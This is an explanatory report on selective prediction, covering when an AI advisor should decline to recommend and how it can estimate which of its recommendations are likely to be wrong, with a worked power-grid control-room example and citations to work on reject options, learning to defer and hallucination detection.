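# When an AI Advisor Should Decline to Recommend

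## What does it mean for an AI advisor to decline?

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends a course of action to an operator, such as a nurse, radiologist or grid controller, who makes the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes an air-traffic controller who can accept, override or modify an AI recommendation. The advisor can give a recommendation on every case or decline on some. Declining means giving no recommendation because one may be wrong or unfounded.

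By default, most machine-learning models return an output for every input, however poor the grounds for it. As early as 1970, Chow and Hellman studied classifiers that can reject a case, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed. It describes such a model as a predictor, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which assesses how likely that answer is to be wrong and either lets it through or blocks it. Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction, and they also use "abstain" or "reject" where this report uses "decline".

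### An advisor in a control room

A hypothetical AI advisor works in the control room of an electricity grid. Equipment nears its limit 1,000 times a day, and each time the advisor can recommend "act" (reroute power now) or "wait". The controller on shift decides. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for similar software agents, which run a simulated grid and alert a human operator when confidence in their proposed action is low.

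A case can end in four ways. The advisor can give the operator right advice or wrong advice. It can also decline, which is a well-placed refusal if the recommendation it held back was wrong, and missed guidance if that recommendation was right and would have helped.

To choose which cases to decline, the advisor needs a confidence score, a number that ranks cases from most to least likely to be answered correctly. Real scores take many values, but the invented counts below use only three score values to keep the arithmetic easy.

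| Confidence score | Cases per day | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

A hypothetical advisor that handles 1,000 cases a day and never declines gives 100 wrong recommendations. With a threshold, the score below which it declines, of 80%, it gives 800 recommendations and 40 of them are wrong. Its coverage, the share of cases on which it gives a recommendation, is then 80%, and its selective risk, the error rate among those recommendations, is 5%. Of the 200 refusals, 60 prevent a wrong recommendation and up to 140 are missed guidance. Raising the threshold to 95% cuts coverage to 50% and selective risk to 2%, which prevents 30 more wrong recommendations but withholds 270 more right ones. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how harmful an error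 is compared with a refusal.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definitions in symbols. For an input x, a predictor f produces the answer, and a selector g equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the probability that g(x) = 1, and selective risk is the expected loss of f(x) given that g(x) = 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate used above.

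The figure is "up to" 140 because a controller who would have waited anyway loses nothing when the advisor withholds a correct "wait". Correct recommendations are easy to count, but whether one helps depends on what the operator would have done alone.

Coverage alone also shows little about whether an advisor declines the right cases. Suppose the advisor declined 200 cases at random. On average it would withhold 20 wrong recommendations and 180 right ones, and its selective risk would stay at 10%. A similar result appeared when Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small language models to choose, before attempting a maths problem, between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, almost the same as the 81.8% it could solve. It had learned how often to delegate but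 not which problems to delegate. Only 79.0% of its choices were correct, whereas attempting every problem would have been the correct choice 81.8% of the time.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. The advisor in the table is calibrated because 90% of the cases it rated 90% prove right, and the other two rows match as well. If it also rated its weakest 200 cases at 90%, only 410 of the 500 cases with that rating (82%) would prove right. Every case would then pass a threshold of 80%, and selective risk would return to 10%.

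### Why a recommendation may be unfounded

Some cases are ambiguous even with full knowledge of how the grid behaves. Two evenings can have the same load, forecast and instrument readings, yet a line fails on one and holds on the other. More records of such evenings would improve the estimate of how often the line fails, but would not show whether it will fail on a given evening. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and Hendrickx and colleagues call declining because of it ambiguity rejection. (They also include cases where the model's form is too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relation, but that is a different problem because a better model would remove it.) *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce ambiguity, so the common description "irreducible" is slightly too strong. For example, a temperature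 sensor on the line might distinguish the two evenings.

Other cases, usually called out-of-distribution, are unlike anything in the data the advisor learned from. Hendrickx and colleagues list several ways this happens: no training set contains every situation, sensors break, conditions change over the years, and someone may design an input to mislead the model. More recent work, such as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), also separates ambiguous cases from novel ones.

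That division suits systems whose input has a fixed form, such as one image or one row of measurements. When people type questions, an advisor can have another reason to decline, because the question may lack needed information or rest on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models on questions without a definite answer, gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. In the control room, an operator might ask whether to act on "the northern transformer" when there are two, or whether to relieve a line that has been out of service since morning.

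An advisor's confidence score can be high even when the question is faulty, since it may have excellent data on both northern transformers. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, that answerability is hard to express as model confidence. Their framework scores answerability separately, and a zero for either answerability or confidence is enough for a full refusal.

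The reasons for declining call for different remedies. Ambiguity calls for a new kind of measurement, a faulty question calls for a conversation with whoever asked it, and an unfamiliar case calls for data from the unfamiliar conditions. In practice, it is hard to tell the reason from a numerical score. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) reviews experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues on scores meant to separate uncertainty in the data from the model's own lack of knowledge. Across a wide range of methods, the two scores had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they ordered cases in nearly the same way. A designer can still build separate checks for each reason, but shouldn't expect one pair of scores to distinguish them.

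### A straight line used too far

Unfamiliar cases are treacherous because the output can look perfectly normal. Take ten measurements, at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, fit a straight line to them, and use the line to predict a new measurement at x = 20. This is extrapolation: using a model outside the range of its data. The standard error of a prediction measures how far off it is likely to be, and Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a course page on straight-line models, gives the formula:

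standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the noise (the scatter of measurements around the line), n is the number of points, x* is the x value of the new prediction, and x̄ is the average of the old x values. Under the root, the 1 accounts for noise in the new measurement, the 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x* is from x̄.

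For the ten points, x̄ is 5.5 and the sum in the denominator is 82.5. The standard error of a prediction is √1.1, or about 1.05, times the noise at the middle and about 1.16 times the noise at x = 10. At x = 20 the last term is 14.5² / 82.5, or about 2.55, and the standard error is about 1.91 times the noise.

The formula accounts for distance, so an advisor using it as a confidence score would rate x = 20 lowest. But the extra uncertainty is only about which straight line is correct. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Prediction Intervals* states the assumption that the new observation follows the same linear model as the sample. Suppose the true relation rises by 1 at each step up to x = 10 and then stays flat. At x = 20, the line predicts about 20, but the true value is 10. If the noise is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.96, so the prediction misses by more than ten standard errors.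 The formula has no term for a bend, and the ten sample points show no sign of one.

Collecting more data at the same positions makes the false reassurance worse. With 100 measurements at each of the ten positions, the standard error at x = 20 falls to about 1.01 times the noise, even though nobody has measured anything beyond x = 10.

Bends like this occur in real data. Penn State's *Extrapolation* describes researchers who counted bacterial colonies on plates containing 0 to 5.80 ml of urine. Their fitted line predicted 34.8 colonies at 11.60 ml, but when they ran the experiment at that concentration, they counted about 15.1.

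Checking how far a case lies from the data is a separate safeguard. Penn State's course page gives an example that predicts skin cancer deaths from latitude, with data centred near 39.5 degrees north. Moving the prediction from 40 degrees to 28 widens the 95% interval by only about 6%, which is easy to overlook. The statistics program Minitab still flags the prediction at 28 degrees as unusual, because that latitude lies far from most of the data. Detectors of unfamiliar cases apply the same idea to images, text and sensor readings. Distance alone doesn't show that the linear relationship fails there, only that there is little data to test it.

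*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more of the usual data can fail to reduce uncertainty, no matter how much is collected. In the proof's simplest case, a hidden coin flip determines every outcome in region B but has no effect in region A, where all the training data comes from. A million observations in region A leave the uncertainty about region B unchanged, while a single observation in region B removes it. This case is extreme, since real conditions usually have something in common, but the grid advisor may still learn very little about an ice storm from ten more mild winters.

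### What declining looks like

The simplest way to decline is to stay silent. Silence takes none of the operator's attention, but the operator can't distinguish it from a crash, and in this control room a blank screen can look like advice to wait. Marot and colleagues heavily penalized silence at the wrong moment. In their scoring, an agent earned 100 points for avoiding a blackout and lost 200 for a blackout without an alarm.

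An explicit message avoids that confusion, and a specific one is more useful. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that a pause should name exactly what is missing, because a generic request for more information leaves the person guessing. The paper is about agents that act on their own, but an operator whose advisor declines also needs to know what is missing. Timing also matters. In the grid competition, an alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and it scored a third less if it named the wrong area out of three.

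An advisor can also give a partial recommendation, limited to what it has grounds for, such as "Wait if the northern line is back by 18:00, otherwise act." GridOptions takes a related approach. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a company that runs a transmission grid. The tool presents evidence for and against a range of options instead of a single recommendation that an operator could only accept or reject.

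When a question is faulty, the best way to decline is to ask for the missing data. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, covers instructions that omit which patient or which order the user means. It counts asking, or listing the candidates for the user to choose from, as abstaining, but not silently picking one. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible responses to a problem with a missing premise. Its training method awards 1.0 for asking, 0.6 for a conditional answer and 0.3 for a plain refusal. It deducts 0.3 for an answer that states an invented assumption and 1.0 for one that hides it. These scores reflect the designers' preferences and apply to word problems, where nobody is waiting for the answer. But in the grid simulation, an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes. If the missing reading takes 20 minutes to find, an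 immediate refusal helps the operator more than a question.

Finally, the advisor can defer by handing the case to a named person or another system, as Yang and colleagues' models did when they delegated a problem to a stronger model. In the control room, the controller already makes the decision, so deferring only adds something if the advisor names someone else, such as a supervisor or a specialist in that type of equipment.

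Researchers differ on what counts as declining. The scoring guide in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) accepts an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's limited knowledge, while Tong and colleagues penalise an answer that openly states its assumption. Two published rates of declining may therefore measure different behaviour. Refusing a harmful request differs from every form of declining described here because it depends on whether an answer would be harmful rather than correct. However, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal representations behind the two kinds of refusal partly overlap in two small models.

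## When is declining better than giving the best guess?

Choosing between the grid advisor's thresholds of 80% and 95% requires someone to decide how bad an error is and how bad a refusal is. C. K. Chow showed how to set the threshold from those two judgments in a 1957 paper on character recognition, and most work on the subject still builds on his answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong recommendation costs 10, a refusal costs 1 and a right recommendation costs nothing. Only the ratio matters, so the unit could be money, minutes or anything else. Let p be the probability that the advisor's best guess is right in the case at hand. If the advisor recommends, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 10 × (1 − p). If it declines, the cost is 1. Recommending is cheaper when

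10 × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.9.

For other prices, divide the cost of declining by the cost of an error and subtract the result from 1. As long as the choice in one case doesn't affect the next, taking the cheaper option every time also gives the lowest total cost. (That condition fails when refusals pile up faster than the operator can handle them.)

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow added a way to calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rate. In the grid example, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% adds 300 refusals, all on cases with a 10% chance of error, so wrong recommendations must fall by 30. If the probabilities are correct, this can be calculated without looking up the right answers.

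Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule for a choice between two answers. The likelier answer always has a probability of at least one half, so the threshold never needs to be lower than that, and an advisor choosing between "act" and "wait" should never decline if a refusal is more than half as bad as an error. Hellman and Raviv also derived a limit on how often the advisor can decline. With a threshold of 80%, every declined case has at least a 20% chance of error. An advisor that would be wrong on 10% of all cases if it never declined can therefore decline at most half of them, and the grid advisor declines a fifth.

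### What happens after a refusal

When an AI advisor declines in a control room, the controller still has to act or wait, and may get it wrong. The penalty for declining is therefore the expected penalty for the controller's own errors, plus a penalty for the extra time. A fixed penalty of 1 is convenient, but it doesn't reflect either of these.

Suppose the unaided controller is right 85% of the time. If each error carries a loss of 10, the expected loss is 1.5 per case. If the extra time adds 0.2, declining has an expected loss of 1.7, and the advisor should recommend when 10 × (1 − p) < 1.7, or p > 0.83. The threshold is now slightly below the controller's own accuracy because a recommendation saves time. An advisor that is right 84% of the time should still recommend, even though the controller alone would be right slightly more often, because the difference in accuracy isn't worth the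 extra time.

The daily totals for the 1,000 grid cases show how much this matters:

| Policy | Cost per day if declining costs 1 | Cost per day if declining costs 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decline below 80% | 600 | 740 |
| Decline below 95% | 600 | 950 |
| Always decline | 1,000 | 1,700 |

With a fixed penalty of 1, the two thresholds tie because guesses on the cases between them have a 90% chance of being right, the break-even point. Counting the controller's mistakes removes most of the stricter threshold's advantage over never declining.

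The 1.7 is an average, and cases that are hard for the advisor may also be hard for the controller. If the controller is right in only 65% of the advisor's weakest cases, declining those cases leads to an average loss of 3.7, compared with 3 for a recommendation that is right 70% of the time. The advisor should then make a recommendation in every case, even those it is least sure of.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give a medical example in *Predict Responsibly*. A model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind, so a rule based only on the model's confidence would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer. They also prove that Chow's fixed penalty for declining is a special case of this comparison, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

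Records of real doctors' diagnoses suggest that it is worth comparing doctors with an algorithm case by case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose damage from diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%, so a choice based on average error would have given the algorithm every image. Raghu and colleagues instead ranked the images by the difference between the expected human error and the expected algorithmic error. With the best split between doctors and the algorithm, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. Part of that gain came from having more doctors look at each image left to them, rather than from choosing the right cases for the algorithm to decline.

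### When the operator can disagree

These calculations assume that the operator follows whatever advice the advisor gives. Madras and colleagues build this assumption into their model by treating any answer from the machine as the decision. But a grid controller can overrule the advisor, so the relevant probability is that the controller decides correctly after seeing the recommendation, rather than that the recommendation itself is right.

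Whether the advisor should decline can depend on how well the controller tells good advice from bad. Suppose an advisor is right 80% of the time, a controller is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the advisor is right in 12% of cases, and only the controller is right in 17%. If the controller always follows the advice, accuracy drops to 80%, so the advisor should decline. But a controller who accepts two-thirds of the good corrections and one-third of the bad ones gains 8 points and loses about 5.7, reaching roughly 87%, so the advice is worth having even though the advisor is less accurate. If the controller accepts half of each, accuracy falls to 82.5%.

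In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) designed a system that advises only when advice is likely to help the person decide. In a large experiment, its users made significantly better decisions than people who received advice by a fixed scheme. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes an advisor that also accounts for how readily a particular person accepts advice and how much contradiction they will tolerate. Building such a profile of a working expert would take long observation, and the profile may go out of date, since people can change how they work once an advisor starts declining.

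### Learning to defer

A designer can apply the comparison to a finished advisor by estimating, for each case, how likely the advisor and the operator are to be right. Madras and colleagues proposed a method called learning to defer, which instead trains the advisor and the deferral rule together on past cases that include the operator's decisions. Training penalizes the system for the advisor's errors on cases it answers and for the operator's errors on cases it defers. The advisor's own errors on deferred cases are not penalized, so training can improve the advisor on the cases where people will use its advice.

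An invented example shows why this can produce odd-looking behaviour. A power grid has 500 overloads a day on old lines, which the controller knows well, and 500 from solar power surges, which are new to everyone.

| Type of overload | Advisor right | Unaided controller right |
|---|---|---|
| Old lines | 88% | 97% |
| Solar surges | 70% | 55% |

With a fixed threshold of 80%, the advisor recommends on old lines and declines on solar surges. If the controller follows its advice, 715 of the 1,000 decisions are right. That is worse than never declining (790) or having no advisor (760), because the advisor and the controller each handle the cases on which the other is better. If the advisor instead declines on old lines and recommends on solar surges, 835 decisions are right, even though the advisor is right 88% of the time on old lines and only 70% of the time on solar surges.

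Training the two parts together could improve on this. Suppose the advisor is a simple model that can't fit both kinds of overload well. Since the controller handles the old lines, training can focus on solar surges. If the advisor's accuracy rises to 80% on surges and falls to 60% on old lines, the total reaches 885, even though the advisor is less accurate on average.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) turned this idea into a practical training method. The method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training pushes the model towards the right answer and, on cases the operator got right, towards "defer" as well. On those cases, the designer can weaken or switch off the push towards the right answer. The paper proves that the ideal solution defers exactly when the operator's chance of being right is at least as high as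 the model's.

They tested the method on simulated data much like the grid example, with two groups of cases and a model limited to straight boundaries. Over 200 trials, it beat separate estimates of the model's and the operator's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only when the push towards the right answer was switched off for cases the operator got right. At the higher settings they tried, it matched the separate estimates.

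On a standard image-recognition task with simulated operators, joint training had an advantage of about one point with the full training set but almost eight points with only 2,000 images. The two approaches performed about equally well when Mozannar and Sontag tested them on classifying offensive tweets. Joint training therefore seems most useful when data is scarce or the model is too simple for the whole task.

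The tweet experiment also showed how overall accuracy can hide harm to one group. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer. When tweets were assigned to the model or the reviewer based on separately estimated confidences, the combined system's gap was 0.449, about twice the model's own, which testing the two separately would have missed.

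In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object to joint training because it makes the advisor weakest on the cases it expects to pass on, so the system becomes fragile if the person is away. In the grid example, a specialised advisor working without the controller would be right in 700 cases, against 790 for the original. Alves and colleagues train the two parts separately and then compare the parts' estimates. This seems safer for an advisor that must sometimes cover for an absent operator, though it loses some accuracy when the operator is present.

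### Missing a danger and raising a false alarm

So far every error has carried a penalty of 10. In a control room, advising "wait" before a line fails is usually much worse than advising "act" when the line would have held. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a missed failure, 4 for a false alarm and 1 for declining. Let f be the probability that the line will fail if nobody acts.

- "Act" is wrong when the line would have held, so its expected cost is 4 × (1 − f). This is below 1 when f is above 75%.
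- "Wait" is wrong when the line fails, so its expected cost is 20 × f. This is below 1 when f is below 5%.

The advisor should decline when the chance of failure is between 5% and 75%. It should therefore recommend "act" only when that is at least 75% likely to be right, and "wait" only when that is at least 95% likely to be right. A single 90% threshold would allow a "wait" with an 8% chance of failure, whose expected cost of 1.6 is higher than that of declining, and block an "act" with an 80% chance of failure, whose expected cost of 0.8 is lower.

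Unequal costs also mean that the best guess may not match the most likely outcome. At a 30% chance of failure, the line will probably hold, but "act" has an expected cost of 2.8 and "wait" has an expected cost of 6. An advisor that had to answer should therefore say "act", even though acting is unnecessary 70% of the time. Declining is better than either because it has a cost of only 1.

The controller's rates of misses and false alarms can also differ. If the unaided controller misses 10% of real failures, raises a false alarm in 20% of harmless cases and needs extra time that adds 0.2 to the loss, declining has an expected loss of 1 + 1.2 × f. The threshold for "act" then falls from 75% to about 58%, while the threshold for "wait" stays near 5%. The "act" threshold moves more because the controller's own decisions have a higher expected loss when a failure is likely.

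Designers can add such thresholds without rebuilding the advisor. Madras and colleagues describe fitting two cut-offs to an existing model's score, so that the model declines to decide any case scoring between them. Alves and colleagues instead train their system with each case weighted by the cost of getting it wrong. They tested it on bank account applications, using a central estimate that a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as a false alarm. Across six scenarios with different costs and alert rates, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The nine fraud analysts in each team were simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the system would predict real analysts' mistakes.

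### Where the rule can fail

Chow's derivation assumes the probabilities are known, but a real advisor has to estimate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals when the estimates are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which can help even when all errors are equally serious. Yang and colleagues note that language models tend to overestimate their competence, so an advisor that relies on its own confidence without correcting it will decline too rarely.

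The best reply is that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it only needs to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Small errors near the threshold also do little harm. With the grid threshold of 83%, the expected loss from recommending on a case whose true probability is 82% is only 0.1 higher than from declining. The reply is much weaker against large errors. If the advisor reports 90% and the truth is 60%, the expected loss from recommending is 2.3 higher than from declining. The estimate of the operator's accuracy can also be wrong. Alves and colleagues cite work by Verma and Nalisnick showing that Mozannar and Sontag's training method distorts that estimate.

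A harder problem is that few people can say how many minutes of a controller's time equal one blackout. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that a designer doesn't have to. The designer can instead fix the highest acceptable selective risk and give as many recommendations as possible, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and make as few errors as possible. The paper proves that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a single cut-off on the expected loss. It also shows that a score only needs to put cases in the right order, because the designer can then choose the cut-off to meet the target.

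An advisor can meet a target for average risk, though, and still recommend on cases that are riskier than the target. The grid advisor meets a selective risk of 5% while recommending on 300 cases with a 10% chance of error, because 500 safer cases bring the average down. To reach 4%, it would have to decline some of those 300 cases. Their scores are identical, so the optimal rule recommends on about 167 of them, chosen at random. A controller might reasonably ask why one case got a recommendation and another with the same score didn't.

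A target still implies a judgment about how bad a refusal is compared with an error. If an error does 10 units of harm, declining when the advisor is 70% likely to be right but answering when it is 90% likely makes sense only if a refusal does between 1 and 3 units. The people responsible can then accept or reject that range, which may be easier than choosing a value at the outset.

The operator's skill also changes. If the controller's accuracy falls from 85% to 75% late in a night shift, the expected loss from declining rises from 1.7 to 2.7, and the threshold for recommending drops from 83% to 73%. A tired controller should therefore receive more recommendations, although tiredness may also make bad advice harder to spot. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since human errors follow common patterns. That helps with a new operator, but not when an operator's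 skill varies from hour to hour.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* with a method that keeps learning while in use. For each case, it either answers itself or chooses one of the people available at that moment, then gets feedback on whether the choice was right. They proved that its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero as it handles more cases. Under their general guarantee, halving the upper bound on that shortfall takes about eight times as many cases.

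The method has two requirements that a control room may not meet. It must sometimes choose at random in order to learn about options it would otherwise ignore, which is hard to justify when a blackout is possible. It must also find out whether each decision was right. If the controller reroutes power, nobody sees whether the line would have failed, so a simulator would have to supply that outcome.

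## How can an advisor tell which of its recommendations are likely to be wrong?

An advisor needs a confidence score before it can apply a threshold, and it has to compute that score without seeing the right answer.

### Predictor and selector

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the predictor f and selector g slightly more generally than we did earlier, with g as the probability of letting an answer through. Most selectors use only 0 and 1, but values in between allow a random choice among tied cases, as when the optimal rule answered about 167 of the 300 tied grid cases.

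El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked when a selector can avoid errors altogether. Suppose a power line fails whenever its load exceeds a fixed but unknown limit. In past records, the line held at every load up to 80% of its rating and failed at every load above 90%, so any limit in between fits the records. An advisor that recommends only when every limit that fits the records leads to the same answer will decline for loads between 80% and 90% and never be wrong about other loads.

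The paper proves that no other error-free strategy can answer more cases. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of cases declined shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of records. With infinitely many candidates, an advisor that must never err may have to decline everything. The strategy also assumes that outcomes involve no chance and that the true rule is among the candidates. Few real tasks meet those conditions, so practical selectors rely on a score and accept some errors.

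### Why ranking matters more than calibration

Suppose the grid advisor is overconfident. A designer compares its scores with past results and rescales them to match the observed frequencies:

| Cases per day | Recommendations right | Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 300 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 200 | 70% | 95% | 70% |

The advisor is now calibrated, but the order of the cases hasn't changed, so the 800 highest-rated cases are the same and contain the same 40 errors. An advisor that rated every case 90% would also be calibrated, since 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are right, but it would have no basis for choosing which to withhold.

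Calibration still matters when the threshold is based on costs. With the original scores, an advisor using the 83% threshold calculated earlier would make a recommendation in every case. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold from results on past cases instead of assuming the scores are accurate probabilities.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that rescaling confidence scores without changing their order does not change the error rate on the cases a model answers, whatever share of cases it answers. The paper also tests temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two possible answers. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, it improved the calibration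 of three networks but barely moved them closer to a perfect ranking. Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score within a range the same value, which erases the order inside that range.

Researchers often summarise ranking quality with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The grid advisor's AUROC is 0.79. A perfect ranking would put all 900 right recommendations first, so the advisor could answer 90% of cases without error. Better scores can bring the advisor only partway to a perfect ranking, because some cases are ambiguous however it ranks them.

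### Scores for classifiers

A neural network that chooses from a fixed list of answers usually assigns each answer a probability. The highest probability is the simplest confidence score, and it requires no extra computation. However, it fails to flag wrong answers to which the network assigns a high probability.

An ensemble can catch some of those errors. The designer trains several networks from different random starting points and treats disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. This resembles El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free strategy, but it compares only a handful of candidate rules instead of all of them. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, averaging five networks improved the ranking more than any other method they tried. However, it takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and it misses errors that all the networks share.

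An alternative to an ensemble avoids training more networks by running one network many times on each case. Each run switches off a random selection of the network's units, a technique called dropout, and the score reflects how much the probability of the top answer varies between runs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared this score with the highest class probability. The two performed almost identically on two sets of small photographs. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, repeated sampling did worse despite the extra computation. At 60% coverage, its error rate was more than 20%, compared with 10% for the highest class probability.

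### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv also designed a procedure for choosing a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with high probability. It works with any confidence score and needs a set of cases with known answers that were not used in training.

The procedure sorts the held-out cases by score, tries a threshold in the middle and counts the errors among the cases above it. A low count could be luck, so the procedure calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If k of the n accepted cases are wrong, the bound b is the solution to

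Σ (n choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

If the true error rate were b, the probability of seeing k errors or fewer would be only δ. When the bound b is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each try halves the remaining range, so 1,000 cases need 10 tries. Each try also adds a chance that a threshold will pass by luck, so the procedure divides the permitted probability of failure by the number of tries.

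Suppose the grid advisor's 1,000 cases are the held-out set, the target error rate is 5%, and the permitted probability of failure is also 5%, which leaves 0.5% for each threshold tried. At a threshold of 80%, the advisor makes 40 errors in 800 recommendations. Its error rate is exactly 5%, but the upper bound on that rate is about 7.3%, so the threshold fails. At 95%, it makes 10 errors in 500 and the bound is about 4.2%, so the threshold passes. The guarantee therefore reduces coverage to 50%. More data would lower the bound. With 10,000 held-out cases in the same proportions, the bound at the 80% threshold would be about 5.7%, low enough for a target of 6%.

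On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 2% on the images the network chose to classify, which were 59% of the total. This counts an answer as right if the true label is among the network's top five guesses. With a single guess, the network could classify only 26% of images under the same guarantee. In all their reported tests, the error rate on new images stayed below the bound.

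The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, and it applies to the average over all answered cases. A poor confidence score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but the advisor may have to decline most cases to meet the target, or may be unable to meet it. Conformal methods, covered later, also set cut-offs from held-out data.

### Scores for language models

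Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give each token a probability. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities produces a score for the whole answer, which takes almost no extra computation if the designer has access to the probabilities. But the score mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording, because the model has to divide its probability between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

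*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate which answers are likely to be wrong by measuring whether repeated answers agree in meaning. The method samples ten answers to the same question, groups those that imply each other, and calculates the entropy of the groups. The entropy is the sum of −p × ln p, where p is each group's share of the probability. In a simpler version, p is each group's share of the ten answers, so the entropy is 0 if all ten have the same meaning, about 0.67 if they split six and four, and about 2.3 if all ten have different meanings. The advisor declines to recommend when the entropy is high.

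Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. Its main drawback is that it needs ten answers for every question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reached the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average by using a better statistical estimate. The grouping step can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the method treated them as different and wrongly indicated uncertainty.

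A simpler approach is to ask the model how confident it is, which takes only a few extra tokens, but its replies may vary too little to show which answers are more likely to be wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an on-device Apple model and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%. Cautious wording is also a weak guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

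A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to predict which answers are wrong. The designer trains it on activity recorded while the model answers questions with known answers. Running a probe takes little compute, but collecting the labelled questions takes work, and the probe may fail on new topics. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a probe had an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy, so repeated sampling is needed only during training. Such a probe is likely to miss the same errors as semantic entropy, since it learns to imitate that score.

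### Asking a model to check itself

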